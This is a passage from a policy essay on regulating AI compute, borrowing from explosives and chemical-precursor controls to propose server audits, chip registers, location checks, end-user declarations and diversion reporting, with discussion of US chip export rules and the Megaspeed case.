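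Testing even a few servers might have changed the outcome in the Super Micro case. According to Gerut, there were hundreds of replicas at the August 2025 audit. If 300 of the 2,107 units were replicas, switching on 20 chosen at random would have had about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Warehouses seldom have enough power for a cluster, but one server needs only about 10 kilowatts, so inspectors could test servers one at a time.

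Thorough testing would not cost the operator much either. If each test took half an hour and four teams worked at once, 299 tests would take about 37 hours, well within the 96 hours the OPCW may spend at a Schedule 2 plant. The operator would lose about 1,200 chip-hours, worth $2,400 at the same rental price. Shutting down the whole site for a day would cost $2.4 million.

How inspectors choose the sample matters as much as its size. They should pick some servers from the owner's register and look for them on the floor, which reveals missing machines, and pick others from the floor and look them up in the register, which reveals undeclared ones. They should test all eight accelerators in each server they pick. If an owner had removed one accelerator from each of 500 servers, 8% of the servers would be incomplete, and 36 full tests would probably find one of them, but tests of only some accelerators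 might not. If an owner has two sites, inspectors should visit both on the same day so that nobody can move servers from one to the other between visits.

### Keeping the stock account

The audit's figure of 2,107 means little unless the auditor knows how many servers should have been there. ATF solves this problem for explosives with the daily summary of each magazine. A data centre could keep the same kind of account:

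opening stock + receipts − disposals = expected closing stock

Suppose the example site starts the year with 50,000 accelerators, receives 1,200 and scraps 1,000. It should end the year with 50,200. If the inspectors find 49,900, the owner has to explain what happened to the other 300.

Disposals are the weakest entry. Assuming 2% of the chips fail and go for scrap each year, 1,000 leave the example site annually. That is more than the 760-chip threshold, so a regulator that ignored scrap could lose track of enough chips for a licensable cluster every year, even if none were stolen. A discarded chip may still be useful to someone who can repair it or tolerate occasional errors. The law should therefore require the owner to record each discarded chip's serial number and either return the chip to the manufacturer or have an approved firm certify its destruction.

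Resale will eventually move far more chips than scrap does. When the owner replaces its H100s with a newer model, all 50,000 may go on sale at once, enough for 65 buyers with 760 each. Explosives rarely cause this problem, since a quarry uses up what it buys. But the account is also easier to check for chips than for explosives, because every accelerator that leaves a data centre still exists, whole or in pieces.

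A central register would let officials compare the owner's account with those of its suppliers and buyers. Chips have serial numbers, so officials could match them one by one, without the rounding differences that complicate the OPCW's comparisons of chemical shipments. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry to track chips along the supply chain. Ansari considers chip registries achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023, so registration could begin at those factories. The regulator would still depend on owners to report what happened to the chips later, and would need inspections to check that they did.

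### Checking location from a distance

Inspectors can confirm where a chip is only on the day they visit, but remote checks could be made between visits. In the method that Ansari considers closest to use, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

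A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. A chip in an unplugged server cannot reply at all, so the regulator would need a rule for missing replies, such as inspecting any server that had not replied for a month. Such a rule would draw attention to servers stored in a warehouse.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. He rates the software version as near-term but says a hardware version with strong protection against tampering still needs research. H100s already have secure components that could sign the replies. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location. An owner who wanted to conceal chips would presumably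 not install it.

Congress has been considering a compulsory scheme for exported chips since May 2025, when Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The first version (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in the chips the bill covered.

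Later versions gave the department more choice. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), published by the House Rules Committee in July 2025, allowed two alternatives to location signals: periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and certificates from American companies that kept secure and continuous control of the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. The committee's March 2026 text allowed a year for the main requirement and required verification only "to the maximum extent practicable".

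In the same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. In mid-November 2026 negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defence authorisation act, whose final text was due in December.

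The choice of mechanism matters more than the dispute over feasibility. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which gives the owner time to prepare. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point is sound. The Super Micro audit of August 2025 was also supposed to provide an inventory at the buyer's premises. The new law could repeat that audit's weakness if the Commerce Department accepted a count as sufficient, so the rules should require auditors to switch machines on.

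Like an export licence, the requirement would not apply to chips that an American owner buys and keeps in the United States, but a domestic licence could use the same software. The regulator could collect a signed reply from each of the example site's 50,000 accelerators every week and compare the replies with the register.

### Finding out what the chips are computing

Location checks and stock accounts don't show how chips are used. Ansari rates methods for checking use by their readiness, based on research published up to early 2026. A method is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or production system exists, "near-term" if engineers could build it without fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype.

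| Method | What it helps to establish | Ansari's rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether declared chips are present and genuine | Currently deployable | Takes many staff and cannot monitor continuously |
| Chip register | Who should hold each chip | Near-term | Relies on owners to report resale and scrap |
| Location check by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | The chip must be switched on and connected |
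| Power monitoring | Whether a large amount of hardware is running | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Other heavy computing uses power in a similar way |
| Billing and usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
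| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

The ratings measure whether a method exists, which is a lower standard than whether it would catch a determined cheat. Only power monitoring, workload monitoring and on-chip metering provide information about what the chips are doing, and the methods that reveal the most are the least ready.

Power is the simplest to measure because the electricity company already meters it. At full load, the example site's servers use about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours a day. The meter would reveal a false report that half of them were idle. But it would miss smaller discrepancies. Removing 95 servers would cut consumption by about 1.5%, which ordinary changes in workload could hide. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, about a quarter of 1% of the site's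 total. Climate simulations and financial modelling also draw heavy power for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

Usage records contain more detail and allow a simple plausibility check. In a 30-day month, 50,000 accelerators provide 36 million chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% of peak speed. If a developer that had rented the whole site declared only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, its chips would have averaged less than 1% of peak speed. Few companies would pay $72 million in rent and use so little of the capacity. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with the site's metered electricity use.

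The records might not show whether the developer had used those hours for training or for answering users' questions (inference). Software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. That may be too inaccurate for routine enforcement. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five-sixths of flagged jobs would not be training. Inspectors could reduce the false alarms by checking only jobs above a certain size. Classification will also become harder if training and inference grow more alike.

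On-chip metering would replace these inferences with a direct count. An H100 already contains counters for operations, memory access and power, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. Ansari discusses two designs that are more secure. One would scatter thousands of security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The other would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it could monitor everything that entered or left the AI chip.

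The sealed processor would be easier to protect, but nobody has established how much it would slow the chip. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators are likely to cooperate, and developing the sealed design for international agreements. This seems the right order for a compute licence. A domestic regulator can punish a company whose counters, bills and power consumption do not match, so it does not need every instrument to withstand attack by a foreign government. The existing counters could also be useful years before new designs became widespread.

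### Protecting model weights and customer data

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A cloud company also holds its customers' data, which may include medical records or business plans. Data centre owners will resist inspection unless the rules protect both the weights and the customer data. Data centres could adapt the managed access rules that chemical plants use.

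To establish whether the chips are present and genuine, inspectors do not need to see any data at all. A visit could go as follows:

1. The inspectors draw a random list of servers after they arrive, and the operator stops anyone from moving equipment.
2. The operator transfers the work on those servers to other machines, erases their memory and disconnects them from the internal network.
3. The inspectors run the known calculation and check each chip's signature.
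4. They record the serial number and whether each accelerator passed, then leave the test equipment behind for the operator to examine or destroy.

The operator could cover screens and network diagrams throughout the inspection. Leaving the test equipment at the site would protect the owner against an inspector who tried to carry data out on it. Both sides would also need to examine the test software beforehand, because a faulty or malicious program could damage the servers.

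Checking how customers use the chips requires more information, but the operator can still limit what it discloses. The regulator could receive each customer's chip-hours under a code number and learn the name only when the total passed a reporting threshold. Even totals can be sensitive, because a rival could infer from them when a developer was preparing a new model. The regulator would have to guard these records as carefully as the companies guard theirs, because a single database of every developer's plans would be an obvious target for spies.

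To check a declared training run more closely, inspectors could have the developer repeat a small part of it. Ansari describes proposals in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and gives the regulator a short digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but any later change to them would alter it. The inspectors would choose a segment of the run at random, and the developer would load the saved weights from the start of that segment onto a cluster that both sides trusted. The developer would then repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the next saved copy. The inspectors would receive only the result of the comparison.

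Repeating 0.1% of a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 760 H100s about nine hours, so the computing required need not be prohibitive. However, Ansari classes the method as needing research. Different hardware can produce small numerical differences, so inspectors would have to decide how closely the results must match. A match would show that the declared run took place as described, but it would not reveal a second run that the developer had left out, so inspectors would also need the chip-hour totals for the whole site.

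Secure areas within the chips could eventually produce some of this evidence automatically. A developer might prove that it had kept a run below a limit or carried out a particular safety test, without showing anyone the model. But the versions Ansari reviewed worked on single accelerators, while advanced training runs use thousands together.

Managed access can answer some narrow questions about compute. Inspectors can check whether a server works, whether a customer has passed a threshold or whether a developer understated the compute used in a training run, all without learning what the model can do. To judge whether the model is dangerous, however, evaluators would have to use it, and the developer would have to trust them with far more than hardware records such as serial numbers.

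## End-user declarations and their limits

An end-user declaration puts in writing what the buyer tells the seller about their plans for the goods. The seller knows little else about those plans at the time of sale, and inspections usually happen after the goods have changed hands. Most declarations identify the buyer, the goods, the quantity, the place of use and the purpose, and include a promise not to pass the goods on without permission.

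A signed end-user declaration will not stop a determined liar, but it makes the lie easier to punish. It also gives an honest seller a defence, unless the seller had reason to doubt the declaration. The protection it offers depends mainly on whether someone who does not profit from the sale checks it.

### Four ways to check a buyer's word

The EU's 2019 precursor regulation requires the buyer to sign a declaration and the seller to check it. If a swimming-pool company orders 200 litres of strong hydrogen peroxide, for example, its representative must show proof of identity and give the company's name, address, tax or registration number, line of business and intended use. The regulation's model form also has the buyer promise to resell the chemical only to customers who make a similar statement. The seller must consider whether the intended use fits the buyer's trade, and may refuse the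 order if it does not. One check covers similar orders for a year, and the seller keeps the record for 18 months. Officials normally see the form only if they inspect the seller or the seller reports a suspicion. This system costs very little, which matters for goods that ordinary businesses buy every day, but it relies on sellers to judge buyers' claims when they have a financial interest in accepting them.

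Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state must obtain a certificate from the recipient government before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to any of the four states outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. In the certificate, the recipient government lists the types and quantities of the chemicals, their end uses, and the end users' names and addresses. It also promises that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or transfer them again. A government can check a local factory far better than a foreign seller can, but its certificate gives little assurance if the government itself wants the weapons. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from exporting Schedule 2 chemicals, which pose a greater risk, to non-members, even with a certificate.

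Drug precursor controls also let governments check shipments with each other before the goods leave. Under the 1988 UN convention, an importing country can ask for advance notice of shipments of the most important precursors. The notice identifies the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, the expected point of entry and the date of dispatch. Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through PEN Online, a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board, the UN body that monitors the drug treaties. More than 160 governments have registered, and in the early 2020s they sent over 30,000 notices a year. The importing authority can check whether the named company exists, holds a permit and plausibly needs that much of the chemical, and can object before the shipment leaves. The main weakness is that if the importing authority doesn't reply, the exporting authority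 may let the shipment go even though nobody in the importing country has checked it.

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the EU, relies on licensing officials in the exporting country, who can compare the buyer's declaration with intelligence that no company has. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from imported ingredients. Its members agree to require export licences for more than 80 chemicals and for some equipment and biological materials. The group also has a catch-all rule for unlisted goods. An exporter needs a licence if officials warn that the goods may be meant for chemical or biological weapons, and must tell officials if it already knows that they are. If one member has recently refused a sale, another member is supposed to consult it before approving the same sale, so that the buyer cannot just try the next country.

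| Design | Who vouches for the use | Who checks before delivery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU customer statement | The buyer | The seller | The seller profits from the sale |
| Schedule 3 certificate | The recipient's government | The exporting government | The recipient's government may be the problem |
| Advance notice for drug precursors | The exporter and importer | The importing government | It may not answer |
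| Australia Group licence | The buyer and exporter | The exporting government | It cannot easily see what happens abroad |

### Chemicals for Iraq and Syria

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in inks and textile dyeing, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Van Anraat said he believed it was for the textile industry, but Dutch judges concluded that he knew it was for poison gas, which Iraq was using against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish population. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, almost two decades after the gas attacks. After appeals, his sentence was sixteen and a half years.

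The declared use was plausible for a few drums. An official who had compared the total ordered with what Iraq's textile mills needed might well have stopped the trade, but the chemical came from more than one country, and no office was adding up the orders.

In the Belgian case, the firms never applied for the licences that would have led an official to ask questions. Between 2014 and 2016, three companies were involved in shipping chemicals to Syria and Lebanon, including 96 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant that is also a precursor of the nerve agent sarin. Since 2013 the EU had required a licence to send the purer grades to Syria. The companies said they had not known of the requirement, and customs officers had let the shipments through. A court in Antwerp convicted the companies in February 2019, fined them and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. Nobody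 has shown publicly that these chemicals went into weapons. A buyer's declaration would have achieved little unless someone had first noticed that the combination of product and destination needed a licence, and customs software is better suited to checking that than a freight clerk working from memory.

A British case went better, partly by luck. In January 2012 officials licensed exports of two fluoride chemicals to a Syrian company that planned to use them in finishing aluminium window frames and showers. The use was believable, but Syria was sliding into civil war. The government revoked the licences that July, after the EU tightened its sanctions, and the chemicals never left Britain. If the exporter had shipped promptly, the revocation would have come too late.

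Asking the importing government would not have helped much in any of these cases. Iraq's government was the customer, and Syria's had its own chemical weapons programme. Either could have vouched for a false declaration within a day. The drug precursor system works because the government receiving a notice usually wants to keep the chemical from traffickers.

A visit after delivery would have done more. Iraq could have refused one, but van Anraat's shipments went on for years, and a refusal after the first would have been a good reason to block the rest. If Iraq had admitted inspectors, they could have asked to see the dye works. They would have needed to come soon after delivery, because a factory uses up a chemical and may leave nothing to count. AI accelerators last for years, so a late visit can still find them, but it would not show who had been using them in the meantime.

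### Know-your-customer checks for chips

Banks must find out who their customers are and who really owns them before opening an account. Chip sellers increasingly have similar "know your customer" duties, which come from export law. Under long-standing US rules, a company with headquarters in China, or with an ultimate parent there, counts as Chinese wherever it takes delivery. A seller who checks only the shipping address will therefore miss that a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese.

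The US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, and some firms apparently took this as a general relaxation. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, pointed out that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. A legal commentary published by Mondaq advised exporters to identify each customer's headquarters and parent company before shipping.

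A cloud provider has to ask the same questions about customers it may never meet. It can check a customer's company registration, owners, bank details and stated purpose, and can repeat these checks because it bills the customer every month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have added a "red flag" to the Commerce Department's know-your-customer guidance for providers that helped certain foreign companies train advanced models. In January 2024 the department had also proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training very large models. It had not finished that rule when President Trump took office a year later.

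Identity checks work best on customers with a reputation to protect, such as well-known companies, which will not usually risk it by giving a false name. The checks are less effective against a front company set up last month, which has no reputation to lose and may have genuine papers.

### H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted the most detailed end-user declaration yet written for AI chips. Until then, its default was to refuse licences to sell advanced accelerators to China. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets officials consider each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies.

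To get this treatment, the exporter must provide nine certifications, three of which concern the chips and the American market. The exporter must report the chip's specifications and how many units it has sold in the United States, and show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The chips it sends to China and Macau may also have no more than half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to American users. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could send 200,000 to China, enough for four copies of the example site.

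The other six come closer to an ordinary end-user declaration:

- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, and none of these will have remote access to them.
- The buyer has described how it will check its own customers.
- The exporter has listed the intended remote users in, or with a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
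- The exporter has described the physical security at the site.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory can choose which sample to test, and it must have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. This independence makes the test an improvement on a signed form. But the test shows only what left the country. Genuine H200s can still go to the wrong building in China, and the rule does not require a laboratory to inspect the chips after they arrive.

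The exporter must certify many things that only the buyer knows, including the list of remote users and the customer checks. The department promises to confirm the relevant certifications routinely, using methods it considers appropriate, but checking a data centre in China would normally require the Chinese government's cooperation. The department expected 100 more applications a year, each taking about half an hour to complete. That estimate seems optimistic because the form requires nine certifications, including one about the capacity of the world's chip factories.

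The condition on trained models also goes well beyond anything in chemical law, which does not control the crops a farmer grows with fertiliser. Taken literally, the condition would stop a customer who rented the chips from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download unless the department agreed. Several leading Chinese developers release their models this way.

Oddly, the rule can also be stricter about chips for a Chinese company's data centre abroad than for one in China. An American exporter can ask for case-by-case review of H200s going to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai, but if the same company wants them for a site in Malaysia, officials start from a presumption of denial.

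### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could use chips in Malaysia by renting them. The November rule limits this by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres, in any country, that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another listed country.

The requirement depends on "knowledge". In US export law, a person knows something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate choice not to look. Suppose a seller receives an order for 5,000 accelerators from a new company in Jakarta whose only announced customer is a Chinese video-game developer. The seller cannot escape the rule by not asking about tenants. A seller who asks and receives a convincing lie is a harder case, because that seller may have broken no rule even though the chips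 are already in Jakarta.

The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore extended the duty beyond the first sale. If a data centre later starts supplying that much computing power to the affected companies, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. Combining the controlled chips with foreign-made equipment does not remove the duty, because the rule has no exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

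A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

If the example site were in southern Malaysia, a Malaysian owner would need a licence for its chips even if every tenant were a local hospital. An American owner would not need one under this provision, but would under the other if it planned to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing. The exemption spares officials many applications, but the location of a company's headquarters is a rough guide to its good faith, since an American parent can be careless about its tenants and a Malaysian bank may be scrupulous.

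### Objections from lawyers, analysts and the region

The lawyers' main complaint is about how the new rule treats past deployments. Companies had built data centres abroad and rented them to Chinese customers while the department's published opinions said that renting was not an export. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of those deployments. An operator who followed the old advice might now have to defend having done so.

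Others questioned how the rule came about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release announcing it, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Who drafted the rule matters because the bureau's licensing officers know which questions exporters can answer and which they will guess at, and must now process the forms.

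Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end South-East Asia's data centre boom. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter export controls. That threat may make them more cooperative, but it may equally persuade them to buy chips from other suppliers when they can.

### Megaspeed

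The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had been one of Nvidia's regional partners. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and no charges had been reported against it by late November.

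The US and Singapore investigated Megaspeed separately. The US Commerce Department began in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Singapore's police and customs had opened an inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases by several companies, including Megaspeed.

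On 24 June 2025, American officials carried out a check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes this as a voluntary post-shipment verification, and adds that Singapore had not heard of America's interest in the company before then. Neither government mentions in its statement whether the officials saw any servers. The equipment that concerned the Singapore police had in any case gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether it had then gone elsewhere.

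To check the companies' declarations, the police needed records from the country the servers came from and the places they went to. They asked the US authorities several times for help in getting information from the server maker Super Micro and, according to the ministry, received little. In February 2026 the police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

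On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the department will probably refuse such licences. In the listing, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). One of the seven firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Two House Democrats have asked the department for records of Nvidia's contacts with officials about the case (EconoTimes, *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe*, 2026).

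Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the listing. A seller can evidently blacklist a customer much faster than a government can, but the blacklist binds only that seller, and the customer can look for another supplier.

An advance notice like those in the drug precursor system would have helped more here than in the Iraqi or Syrian cases, because Singapore and Malaysia were transit points or hosts, not the suspected end users. If Washington had told both governments which servers were coming and where they should end up, officials could have checked the deliveries on arrival. But Singapore would have had less reason to act than a party to the drug convention has, because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police were investigating offences under Singapore's own law.

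Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies in related server cases, with offences that include fraud by false representation and carry up to 20 years in prison. Police seized or froze assets worth more than 56 million Singapore dollars (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). In the United States, wilful export violations also carry up to 20 years, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $3 billion for the $1.5 billion of chips at the example site. The penalties for a false declaration are therefore already heavy, but the police in Singapore lacked a way to show that a declaration was false.

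### Tenants who never touch the chip

A company that diverts a chemical has to move it, and a lorry or a ship's manifest may expose the diversion, whereas a remote user of computing power moves only data. The customer might sign a contract in Hong Kong, log in to a data centre in Johor and download a finished model while all 50,000 accelerators stay where the owner said they would be. An inspector who tested the accelerators would find them present and genuine even if the original end-user declaration were out of date.

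When a company buys chips to rent out, its end-user declaration at the time of sale describes the tenants it has or hopes to have. If rental contracts last three months on average and the chips last five years, each chip will have about 20 tenants.

The facts behind an end-user declaration can change without anyone signing a new contract. If a Chinese company rents 600 H100s at the example site in March, it is below the November rule's threshold. If it takes another 200 in July, it crosses the threshold, and the operator needs a licence for chips it has owned for years. If a Singaporean tenant with 2,000 H100s accepts a takeover offer from a group in Shanghai, the tenant will have a Chinese parent even though no chip, user or password has changed. The rule also covers indirect access, so a reseller that rents 2,000 chips and splits them among its own clients has to find out who those clients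 are and tell the operator.

Renting compute gives the regulator one advantage over selling chemicals, because a cloud provider that discovers a false declaration can close the account the same day. A chemical seller loses control of the goods once they ship, and in van Anraat's case the courts could only punish him afterwards. The cloud customer keeps whatever it has already computed, but a training run stopped in its second week produces a much weaker model than one that finishes. Checks during the contract are therefore more useful than additional questions at the start.

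### A declaration for the example site

The January rule, without its parts on American supply and exports, is a reasonable starting point for a domestic compute licence. The declaration below assumes that the cloud company is the main licensee, and that the fund, the building's operator and the developer each sign to confirm the facts they control.

| Item | What the example site would declare | When to update it |
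|---|---|---|
| Parties | The four firms, their headquarters, ultimate parents and responsible persons | Before a planned change of ownership, and otherwise within days |
| Equipment | The address, and the model and serial number of all 50,000 accelerators | When chips arrive, move, fail or leave |
| Use | How many chips the developer will use and how many the cloud company will rent to others | Every quarter |
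| Large tenants | Every customer using 76 or more accelerators, with its headquarters, parent and general purpose | Before access begins, and when the customer's use or ownership changes |
| Resellers | Anyone who rents capacity in order to rent it out again, and their own large clients | Before access begins |
| Customer checks | How the cloud company verifies identity and ownership, and who can overrule a refusal | Every year |
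| Security | Guards, locks, account controls and protection of model weights | Every year, and after a serious breach |
| Transfers | A promise not to sell, lend or move the chips without notice | Before each transfer |
| Access | Consent to random tests of servers and to comparison of the declaration with billing records | For the life of the licence |

The level of 76 accelerators is a tenth of the licence threshold of 760 used earlier. It would keep the list manageable, because at most 657 customers could rent 76 accelerators each at the same time, even if the whole site were rented out. In practice, a few large tenants would probably take most of the site. A student who rents eight chips for a weekend would show the cloud company a payment card and stay off the regulator's list, unless the student accumulated enough chip-hours over the year.

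Officials could check some of these items without trusting any of the four firms. Company registers list parent companies, although some registers are poor. Manufacturers have the serial numbers. Billing records would reveal whether a tenant had declared 100 accelerators but was paying for 3,000. The tenant's purpose is harder to verify, and a long description of it would add little that officials could check. The form should therefore ask only for a broad category, such as training, answering users' questions or scientific simulation, which inspectors could compare with the pattern of use.

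A named director at each firm should sign the declaration, because a junior clerk who fills in the form may not know who the tenants are. Failing to correct an outdated declaration should carry the same penalty as making a false one. Otherwise an operator could declare its tenants honestly in January and say nothing when they changed in July.

Front companies would remain the main weakness. Ten tenants with 75 accelerators each, all secretly working for one developer, would not appear on the list. The cloud company is in the best position to notice them, since they might share a bank account, an administrator or a destination for copied data. But it would also earn about $1.1 million a month in rent from the ten of them at $2 per chip-hour, which gives it much the same conflict of interest as the merchant selling hydrogen peroxide. A regulator would therefore need to check the smaller accounts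 itself from time to time.

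## Detecting and punishing diversion

A thief can empty an explosives magazine a week after an inspection, and a buyer can keep a promise for a year and then sell the goods. Between inspections, regulators of explosives and precursors depend on sellers and owners to report signs of diversion, and on identification marks that let police trace what they recover. Sometimes this information has reached the right office and nobody has acted on it. In other cases, fines and licence revocation could not punish offenders because they had no money or licence left to lose.

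### Reports from sellers and owners

The EU's 2019 precursor regulation lists signs that should make a seller suspicious, such as a customer who is vague about the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination of chemicals, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Sellers must report a suspicious purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours, even if they refused the sale. Each member state runs a contact point that takes reports around the clock. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of discovering them.

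US explosives law requires holders to report thefts and losses to ATF and the local police by the same deadline. GAO counted 205 cases over about three years, or five or six a month nationwide. That rate is reassuring only if owners notice and report missing explosives. Inaccurate daily summaries, the violation ATF finds most often, can hide a small theft, and an owner who is selling explosives illegally will not report a loss.

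ATF's inspectors also refer their own suspicions to the agency's criminal investigators. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General estimated that they made 545 such referrals between fiscal years 2006 and 2011. It had to estimate because ATF could not easily count the referrals or find out what had become of them. Inspectors and investigators used separate databases, and neither group could open the other's.

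### Tracing explosives to the last lawful holder

US manufacturers must mark their explosives with their name and the place, date and shift of manufacture. If police recover a stolen stick of dynamite, ATF's Bomb Data Center can trace it to the last lawful holder by asking the manufacturer, and then each buyer, who they sold that batch to. The EU has required a unique, machine-readable code on civil explosives since 2013, and companies must keep records for ten years of who held each item. Printed marks seldom survive a blast, so Switzerland also requires manufacturers to mix in tiny coded particles that investigators can look for in the debris.

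The records needed for American traces are often missing. Licensees have to keep them for only five years, but many requests concern older explosives, so the Bomb Data Center relies on sales data that manufacturers provide voluntarily. ATF did not know what had happened to the records of 4,643 of the 8,065 licensees that closed between 2006 and 2011. It also did not know how many of these companies had any records to hand over, because some obtain a licence only to qualify for public contracts and never buy explosives. Licensees also do not have to record how they use what they buy, so even when a trace shows that a quarry bought a stolen stick of explosive, the police must work out for themselves how it left the quarry.

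### Oslo and Islamic State

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then shot dead 69 on the island of Utøya. Through Global Shield, an international customs project that monitors trade in explosives precursors, Norwegian customs had already learned that he had ordered chemicals from a company in Poland. The order was worth only about 120 kroner ($20). Customs passed his name to the Police Security Service in late 2010, along with dozens of others, but the service did not follow up before the attack.

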